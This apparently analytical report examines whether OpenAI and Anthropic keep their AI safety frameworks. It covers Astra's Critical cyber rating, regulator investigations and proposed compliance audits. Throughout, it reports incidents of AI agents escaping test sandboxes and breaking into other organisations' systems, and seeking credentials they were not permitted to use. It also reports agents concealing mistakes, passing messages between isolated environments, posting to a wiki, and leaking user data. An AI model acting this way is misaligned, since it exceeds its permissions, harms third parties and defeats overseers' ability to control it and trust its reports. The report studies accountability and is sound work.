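In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold.

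Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. One way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The other way is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, and whether the July models did so depends on how new the attack was and how well defended the victim was. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and pointed to an ongoing review.

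OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies that it never gave that rating to the models involved in July. The promise to halt requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until it rates a model Critical, so anyone who looks only at the sacrifices companies make to keep their promises will miss cases in which a company avoided one by giving a lower rating.

### What OpenAI paused, and when

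Two weeks after the experts' criticism, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. The order of events shows how much of the slowdown the framework could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | After the break-in, OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, then restores them gradually. It also pauses certain frontier training for two weeks |
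| 25 July | Fortune publishes the experts' criticism |
| Early August | An OpenAI engineer tells a security conference that the company is "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this, pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls, and requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
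| 18 August | OpenAI announces that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The two-week pause is the best-known part of the slowdown, but the framework probably did not cause it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that the pause followed the break-in and was meant to harden the training systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise describes OpenAI tightening its controls after the incident and finding "soon after" that Astra might be Critical.

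This fits poorly with OpenAI's statement to reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company may have meant that it had already planned some of them. If so, dated plans from before July would be the best evidence it could publish.

The framework is more likely to have prompted the measures of 7 August. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, and later wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the measures, so the rating can't have delayed its release by more than that. The delay may have been much shorter, but OpenAI never published the release date it had originally planned.

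OpenAI incurred real costs, but they are hard to total. In August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that expense came from the incident, not the promise.

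### The restricted release

OpenAI also limited what customers could do with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while for developers who reach the model through their own software, the task would stop.

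These restrictions limited OpenAI's sales of defensive cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was relying on these sales for important revenue, and that they were among the top priorities of its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI planned to widen access later, so it was postponing much of this revenue rather than giving it up.

OpenAI kept the limits in place after the September launch. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as Critical, and only approved users could get a version that refuses fewer security requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A company that wanted only good publicity in September would have had less reason to keep the restrictions in November.

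### Whether Astra deserved the rating

If OpenAI had exaggerated Astra's abilities, the pause would look more like advertising. Two outside tests bear on this.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and a mobile device. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

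That seems inconsistent with a threshold that requires attacks on hardened systems. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser, whereas Irregular had switched off the browser's main protective barrier for its test, so the two tests measured different things. Still, a company that wanted to rate Astra only High could have used results like Irregular's to argue for it, but OpenAI chose the rating that obliged it to do more.

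The UK's AI Security Institute provided stronger support in December. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier tests of this kind deliberately included a weak route for models to find, but this one did not. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

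| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's rating, particularly the part of the threshold about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

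The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and no security team was trying to stop the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. These conditions don't make the rating look inflated, because the threshold concerns what a model can do, not what OpenAI lets the public do with it. Sol's failures suggest a real jump in ability between the two generations, though Thesis9 reports that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The results can't settle the July dispute, because the unreleased model involved in it was not one of the three tested.

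### Other reasons OpenAI might have slowed down

An accurate rating still doesn't show why OpenAI paused. The company had at least two commercial reasons to look careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause, two explanations that are compatible.

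Publicity is a plausible motive, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release freely is also telling customers that the model is capable. OpenAI gave the news to Axios first. But safeguards that interrupt customers' ordinary work are poor advertising, and OpenAI could have announced the rating with much less disruptive ones.

A shortage of computing power explains the pause less well. Pausing a large training run frees chips for other work, so a company short of chips might welcome an excuse to do it. But OpenAI also added monitoring that used more computing power, both in research and in the released product, and a company whose main problem was a lack of chips would probably not have chosen to do that.

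The government probably did not explicitly ask OpenAI to delay the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". OpenAI may still have acted with the government in mind, since officials had briefed companies that week on a planned process for evaluating models before release.

Fear of liability probably explains some of the security work, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company and a second break-in would have been much harder to defend in court. Fear of liability explains the cyber rating less well. OpenAI's framework under California law contained no promise to halt, and a company worried mainly about lawsuits might hesitate to publish a finding that its product had reached the most dangerous level the company had defined.

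The July break-in is the main reason not to read much into the pause, because it made caution more valuable to the reputation of any company in OpenAI's position. Suppose that after such an incident 80% of sincere companies would slow down, and 50% of those that care only about their image. The ratio is 1.6, which would raise the probability that OpenAI is sincere from 50% to about 62%. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop important work when it wants to, but it is only modest evidence that OpenAI would have done so without the incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more impressed and thought the pause could be a guide for handling safety concerns in future.

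### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced much less public pressure when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Claude 4 system card, those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Results like these led Anthropic to apply the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

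The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block detailed help with weapons. An earlier version, tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model.

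The timing is better evidence than the cost. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model would quite probably need ASL-3 safeguards. This was three months before that model's release, and no incident had forced Anthropic to say it.

Anthropic did not delay Opus 4 long enough for outsiders to notice, and it made its security standard easier to meet eight days before the release. A shortage of computing power can't explain why it added safeguards that use more of it. Fear of liability could explain the classifiers, since a lawsuit over a biological attack might ruin a company with or without a framework. Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer. OpenAI recalled, when it announced the Astra finding, that in June 2025 it had described its own plans for stronger biological safeguards as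 its models approached its High threshold. We can't tell from the public record whether both frameworks were working or both companies had the same commercial reasons to act.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* lists Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan among the early users. Anthropic released a safer version more widely in June, and one of its product leaders told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

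Restricting the model was costly, but Anthropic wasn't keeping a promise by doing so. The company explained in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, and by then it had also dropped its old commitment to pause. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put caution ahead of sales, which bears on its sincerity, but an auditor can't count it as compliance.

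The cost may also have been smaller than it looks. Anthropic kept some of the world's largest companies as customers, and the restriction made the model famous. OpenAI soon followed with its own cybersecurity model and access program, which suggests selective access can be a good way to sell such models.

A shortage of computing power is a more serious rival explanation here than for Astra, because a company without enough chips to serve everyone would also limit a large new model to a few dozen customers. The June version had additional safeguards, which suggests that safety was at least part of the reason for waiting, but Anthropic could also have acquired more computing capacity in those two months. It had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with American officials, who may have asked it to wait. Fear of liability could also have been a motive, since the model can break into other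 people's computers.

### Records that would tell the explanations apart

Much of the missing evidence should exist inside the companies. The most useful would be dated records that weren't written for the public, because outsiders could compare the dates with the timing of press coverage, criticism and government contacts.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
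|---|---|---|
| The framework | Safety staff cite the threshold and recommend a pause before any public criticism | Executives decide to pause first and look for a clause afterwards |
| Publicity | Communications staff propose the pause or choose its timing | The company starts the pause before planning any announcement |
| Shortage of computing power | Every chip is in use, and the restrictions end when new ones arrive | Chips stand idle during the pause |
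| Government request | Officials ask for a delay before the company decides on one | The company first contacts officials after deciding |
| Fear of liability | Lawyers recommend the pause and name likely lawsuits | The company goes well beyond its lawyers' advice |

For Astra, the original release calendar would be especially valuable because it would show how long the release was delayed. Records of the first cyber tests would also help. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that its evaluations "over the past few days" had led to the finding. If no earlier version of Astra was capable enough to worry about, the framework worked quickly. If similar results had been available before the July break-in, OpenAI would appear to have acted on them only once people were watching.

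Internal records can also mislead, because executives who expect an audit may attribute a decision to the framework in the minutes when they made it for other reasons. Chip usage logs and release calendars are harder to fake, because many people rely on them for everyday work.

### When a framework rarely forces a choice

This method may rarely apply, because a good framework might seldom cause delays if the company takes it seriously and builds the safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic made roughly this argument in August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing. According to Axios, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If Anthropic was right, it could continue because it had prepared. But a company that was ignoring the danger would also have continued, so the lack of a pause doesn't by itself show that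 a company is following its framework.

The objection is largely correct. With the earlier invented numbers, 70% of sincere companies and 95% of the others would go through any given occasion without a costly model delay. Seeing no delay on one occasion therefore lowers an outsider's confidence that a company is sincere only from 50% to 42%. Five such occasions would lower it to about 18% if they were independent. The same people make the decisions each time, so the occasions wouldn't be entirely independent and the real drop should be smaller.

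An "occasion" should mean a case in which the framework could plausibly have required a substantial sacrifice from the company. A company whose models are nowhere near a threshold has had no occasions, so its clean record should barely count either way. An auditor should list the occasions before counting the delays. The list should include models that a company rated just below a threshold, since a lenient rating is the easiest way to avoid a sacrifice.

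Smaller sacrifices are also much more common than pauses. Companies use computing power for monitoring, lose customers to false alarms, deny staff access to models they would like to use, and turn down sales. An auditor could record these for every release. OpenAI's estimate of a 20% monitoring overhead is a good start, because the company could report its overhead again next year and outsiders could see whether it had cut back on monitoring once attention moved elsewhere.

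Outsiders should be careful about rewarding pauses for their own sake. If investors and journalists treat every pause as proof of sincerity, companies will learn to announce pauses that don't delay their work, such as a break in a training run that was already waiting for new chips. A company that prepared its safeguards a year early deserves at least as much credit as one that had to stop for two weeks to build them, but outsiders can only give that credit if the company publishes enough to show when it did the work.

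## What companies, employees and regulators disclose

OpenAI holds the records that would explain its pause on Astra, and outsiders can't reconstruct them from public documents. But some inside information gets out. Companies sometimes admit failures, employees sometimes contradict the official account, and American regulators have been demanding documents since the summer of 2026.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

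Anthropic's October 2024 review is still one of the few in which a developer publicly compared its own conduct with its framework. Anthropic admitted four lapses, including finishing some tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of some tests.

A company rarely has a reason to invent faults, so an outsider can accept that these lapses happened. Anthropic's judgement that they posed minimal risk deserves less trust, because any company would like its lapses to be minor. An auditor should therefore check that judgement separately. Anthropic had already recorded the missing techniques in an internal Capability Report, so a reviewer with access to that report could have done so.

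Anthropic also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. This candid conclusion suggests that the list may have been incomplete, since a company with weak tracking will miss some lapses. The policy updates Anthropic posted through May 2026 include no second such list, though it may have reported later lapses elsewhere.

### OpenAI's six incidents and its new deadlines

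OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents on 16 September 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company's models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate.

Outsiders can't tell from these admissions about the models' behaviour whether OpenAI broke its framework, because a model can misbehave even when its developer follows its framework fully. The more useful admission came from Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, who told Axios that the company had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour.

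OpenAI was under pressure when it made the disclosure. On 4 September, outside researchers had published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting such cases. It published the framework 11 days later.

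Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

The two deadlines are new promises, and they are more exact than most of what safety frameworks contain. But outsiders can't check them without knowing when each period began, so each report would have to give the dates when someone flagged the case and when the reviewers assigned it to a track. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside both deadlines. OpenAI also allows delays on security or legal grounds.

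The public record does not show whether OpenAI has met either target, so the verdict for now is "not verifiable". OpenAI made another disclosure on 25 September, seven business days after publishing the framework. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, reports that OpenAI's agents had sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Outsiders cannot tell whether the disclosure was on time without knowing when someone flagged the case. OpenAI could make this possible to check by publishing a dated log of cases.

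A reporting deadline also does not address slow detection. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

### Why counting admissions misleads

The number of incidents a company admits is roughly

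incidents × share the company finds × share of those it publishes.

Suppose one company has 20 incidents, finds 90% of them and publishes 90% of those it finds, so it discloses about 16. A second company has 60 incidents, finds 30% of them and publishes 20% of those it finds, so it discloses about four. Judged by the number of disclosed incidents, the second company looks four times better than the first, even though it had three times as many incidents.

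In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The search raised Anthropic's count of known break-ins from zero to three, although its models were no more dangerous than before. According to Brinsa, two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

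KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that month that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of models escaping containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI may have had no such cases, may not have looked for them, or may have decided not to publish them.

It is more useful to ask what prompted each admission.

| Admission | What prompted it |
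|---|---|
| Anthropic's four lapses, October 2024 | Its own review of its first year under the policy |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face had detected the attack and described it publicly five days earlier |
| Anthropic's three break-ins, 30 July 2026 | A search of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's posts on the wiki, 5 September 2026 | A report by outside researchers the day before |
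| OpenAI's six incidents, 16 September 2026 | The reporting process it promised after the wiki report |
| OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, by November 2026 | An investigation by California's attorney general |

Both of Anthropic's admissions are fairly good evidence of candour, because outsiders would probably not have found the problems. OpenAI's first admission about the wiki is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had already published. Its disclosure of the six incidents falls between the two, because OpenAI chose to reveal them but had just learned that outsiders could find such incidents without its help.

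### What employees can report, and to whom

Employees can see things that their company has decided not to publish. Anthropic has had a formal channel for reporting possible breaches of its framework since at least October 2024, when its policy let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Anthropic promised to investigate reports, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and send any report about the officer's conduct to a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy on noncompliance reports, which added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

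The informal route could matter because many disputes over frameworks arise from ambiguous wording, and an employee who is unsure what a clause means may be reluctant to file a formal accusation. But the channel mostly informs Anthropic's management and board. Outsiders don't learn how many reports came in or what happened to them unless the company publishes that.

In California, SB 53 prohibits developers from preventing or punishing an employee's report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so employees can also report a breach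 of the framework.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

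These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a breach while building a product may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would probably protect a report of lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 does not list journalists among the people an employee may tell, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gives leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, so an OpenAI employee who goes to a newspaper takes a much larger risk than one who goes to the attorney general.

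How likely a breach is to come out also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it outside the company. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

If only five know, the chance is 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because people's decisions aren't really independent, but they suggest that employees are a better check on widely known failures than on decisions made by a few executives. For the same reason, it matters who can read a company's unredacted risk reports. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed that group from all regular staff to at least 200 people. That should still be enough for someone to notice a false statement, if they include people who know the facts.

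### The testing of GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that its tests had rated the model no higher than medium risk in any category. Two months later, people who had worked on the model told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing in one week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. One whistleblower told the *Post*, "We basically failed at the process", and said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

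An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI described the result of the tests and the whistleblower described how the company got there. OpenAI's framework set no minimum length for testing, so a one-week rush would not have broken it. Neither would planning a party before the results were in, as long as OpenAI could still have cancelled the launch.

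The staff account gives outsiders a reason to trust the rating less. A company that has chosen its launch date has a strong motive to find that the model passed, and people working under that deadline have less time to look for problems. An outsider reading only OpenAI's announcement would not have known about the pressure.

Staff accounts also have weaknesses. Anonymous sources are hard to question and may have seen only part of the process, and people who are unhappy with their employer are more likely to talk. In this case, a few dated documents would settle most of the disagreement: the test logs, the launch plan, and the record of who approved the rating and when.

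### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand documents like these. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena seeking more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

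Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Nobody appears to have brought a case under SB 53 itself, and no court has yet decided what complying with a safety framework requires.

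Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. If OpenAI's staff saw those signs and carried on, its explanation that it had underestimated the model would be much less convincing.

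OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It has described only a handful of cases in public, but the two counts may not be comparable, because one published report can cover many events and some of the 80 may have been too minor to meet OpenAI's criteria for disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

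The claims in California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI are allegations that no court has tested. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

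In August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

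The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Officials told reporters that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two weeks after confirming it, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas.

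The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the inquiry whose account to Axios is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents and the companies' protections against them, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC also plans to request information from METR.

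Together, incident records and marketing materials can help the FTC prove deception. The agency has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. If a company tells business customers that its agents run in isolated environments, investigators can compare that claim with what its engineers knew at the time.

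The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Neither test determines whether a company followed its safety framework. A promise to halt development at a certain threshold may matter greatly to the public but have little effect on which chatbot someone chooses. The FTC could therefore prove that a company misled its customers without examining most of its framework, or drop the case against a company that had broken several of the framework's promises.

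### What compelled documents can settle

A company chooses what goes into a system card, and employees can describe only what they saw. A regulator can demand every document on a subject, including ones written before anyone expected a dispute, and can question executives under oath. It can therefore establish what a company knew and when, which most disputes over frameworks depend on.

A subpoena also makes missing evidence more informative. In the earlier example, a company that published no proof of its security work still had a 44% chance of having kept its promise, because only 20% of compliant companies would have published any. If 95% of compliant companies could produce a record in answer to a subpoena, a company that produced none would have only a 5% chance of having kept the promise. This inference holds only if the company answers in full, and Bonta says OpenAI has not done so.

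Compelled documents also have limits. They can show that executives rejected a safeguard the safety team recommended, but not whether it would have worked. Lawyers may have shaped what employees wrote down. And regulators usually begin with a suspected violation, so their cases, like watchdogs' lists, can't provide a compliance rate.

The public may also wait a long time to see the documents. Federal law keeps most of what the FTC collects this way confidential, and if a case settles, the documents may never become public. Outsiders know about the more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI because Bonta chose to sue and put the number in his complaint.

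### Why the records can't be compared

A fair comparison between companies would need the same definition of an incident, the same reporting period, and the number of tests each company ran. Suppose one company reports 80 incidents in 200,000 test runs and another reports 10 in 5,000. The first company has eight times as many incidents, but its rate is one-fifth as high (0.04% versus 0.2%). Even the rates would mislead if one company monitored its runs more closely than the other.

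Current reporting laws do not provide this information. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but this mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in because it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents, and that expanding them would be more durable than relying on voluntary disclosure.

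The EU's code of practice sets shorter deadlines for some cases. These are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to regulators, not the public, and an episode like the wiki posts does not clearly fit any of the categories.

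*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California could implement SB 53, argues that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Wider reporting would help regulators more than outsiders, at least at first. From 2027 California must publish yearly summaries of the incident and employee reports it receives, but these will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to tell which company had which incidents.

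## Reviews by outsiders with access to the company

Regulators who demand documents usually start from a suspected violation and may never publish what they find. A company can also invite an independent party to do a compliance review. The reviewer gets some inside access and checks whether the company follows its own framework, including the promises nobody suspects it of breaking. Such a review could settle many verdicts that are now "not verifiable", such as those on security controls. By late 2026 several outside groups had access to Anthropic or OpenAI, but mostly to assess how dangerous the models were rather than whether the companies followed their frameworks.

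### How a compliance review would work

Homewood and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for such a review. The first decision is who should do it, and no existing type of firm has all the skills. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have experience checking compliance and handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when the plan came out in 2025. Law firms are good at interviewing people and gathering evidence. Legal privilege can also protect their findings from disclosure, which might make a company more open with its reviewer but would make a bad result easier to hide. The plan's middle option is an accounting firm that hires an evaluation group as a subcontractor.

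The next decision is what evidence the reviewer may see. The table lists the plan's four kinds, which generally become more revealing and more sensitive from top to bottom.

| Kind of information | What it can show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers |
| Procedural | Whether the promised processes exist | Internal reports, approval emails, request tickets |
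| Operational | What staff do from day to day | Interviews, meetings, watching a task from start to finish |
| Technical | Whether the safeguards are in place and work | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests |

The reviewer also needs criteria for judging the evidence. Grading each promise as written takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow, but vague promises leave the grade open to interpretation. The alternative, already used in financial auditing, is to turn each promise into an objective and then into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any deviations.

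After a review, the company can publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. If it fails the review, it can carry on as normal or delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas or in all of them. Reviews can happen whenever the company likes, on a schedule, or before events such as a release. Staff may behave better than usual when they know a review is coming, which would be an advantage before a release.

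Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two versions below for their first review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation group | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the promises as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
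| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas are fixed | Delay some actions until more key areas are fixed |
| Timing | No schedule | Every year | Every year |

A minimal review would be nearly useless to outsiders, because even a company that cared only about its reputation would let accountants read its organisation charts and then announce that it had been independently reviewed. The results start to be informative when the company has agreed beforehand to publish them.

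### One promise turned into controls

OpenAI's disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex is a good one to try this on, because the public record could not settle it. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. The objective would be that no such model reaches large-scale use inside OpenAI until the company has accepted the safeguards as good enough. These controls are an illustration, not OpenAI's own:

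| Control | Evidence the reviewer would ask for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule states how much internal use counts as large-scale | The rule and its date | Procedural |
| The Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on misalignment safeguards before use reaches that level | The report, the group's minutes, and usage logs showing when use reached the level | Procedural and technical |
| Nobody can give more teams access without approval | Access settings, and the approval tickets for a random sample of teams | Procedural and technical |
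| A monitor can stop a forbidden action as well as record it | A test in which the reviewer makes a model attempt one | Technical |
| Staff who deploy models internally know the rule | Private interviews | Operational |

OpenAI would apparently have failed the fourth control in February 2026, because it wrote in the system card that its monitor reviewed actions only afterwards. It would probably also have failed the second, since it argued that it did not need a report. Whether either failure broke the framework depends on how one reads the clause. The reviewer would have to settle on a reading before looking at the evidence, and publish that reading. But the reviewer could answer some questions that outsiders argued about for months, such as when large-scale use began, just by checking a log.

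Checking a promise through a list of controls can also make the promise easier to satisfy. Under the plan, the company or a firm it hires writes the list. One of the plan's mock controls is that two team members are designated to monitor a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough. A company could pass this control even if those two people never looked at the safety case. The reviewer should therefore first ask whether passing every control would mean the company had kept its promise, and the company should publish the list so that outsiders can ask the same question.

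### What a review could cost

Reviewers who see details of a company's security could leak them, or someone could steal them from the reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR, which evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open, or by keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

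Reviews also take up managers' time and cost money, which is a greater burden for small companies. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may pass a company that should fail, and one who misunderstands the evidence may harm a company that did nothing wrong. If a promise is vague enough, the reviewer ends up checking only whether the company completed the formal steps.

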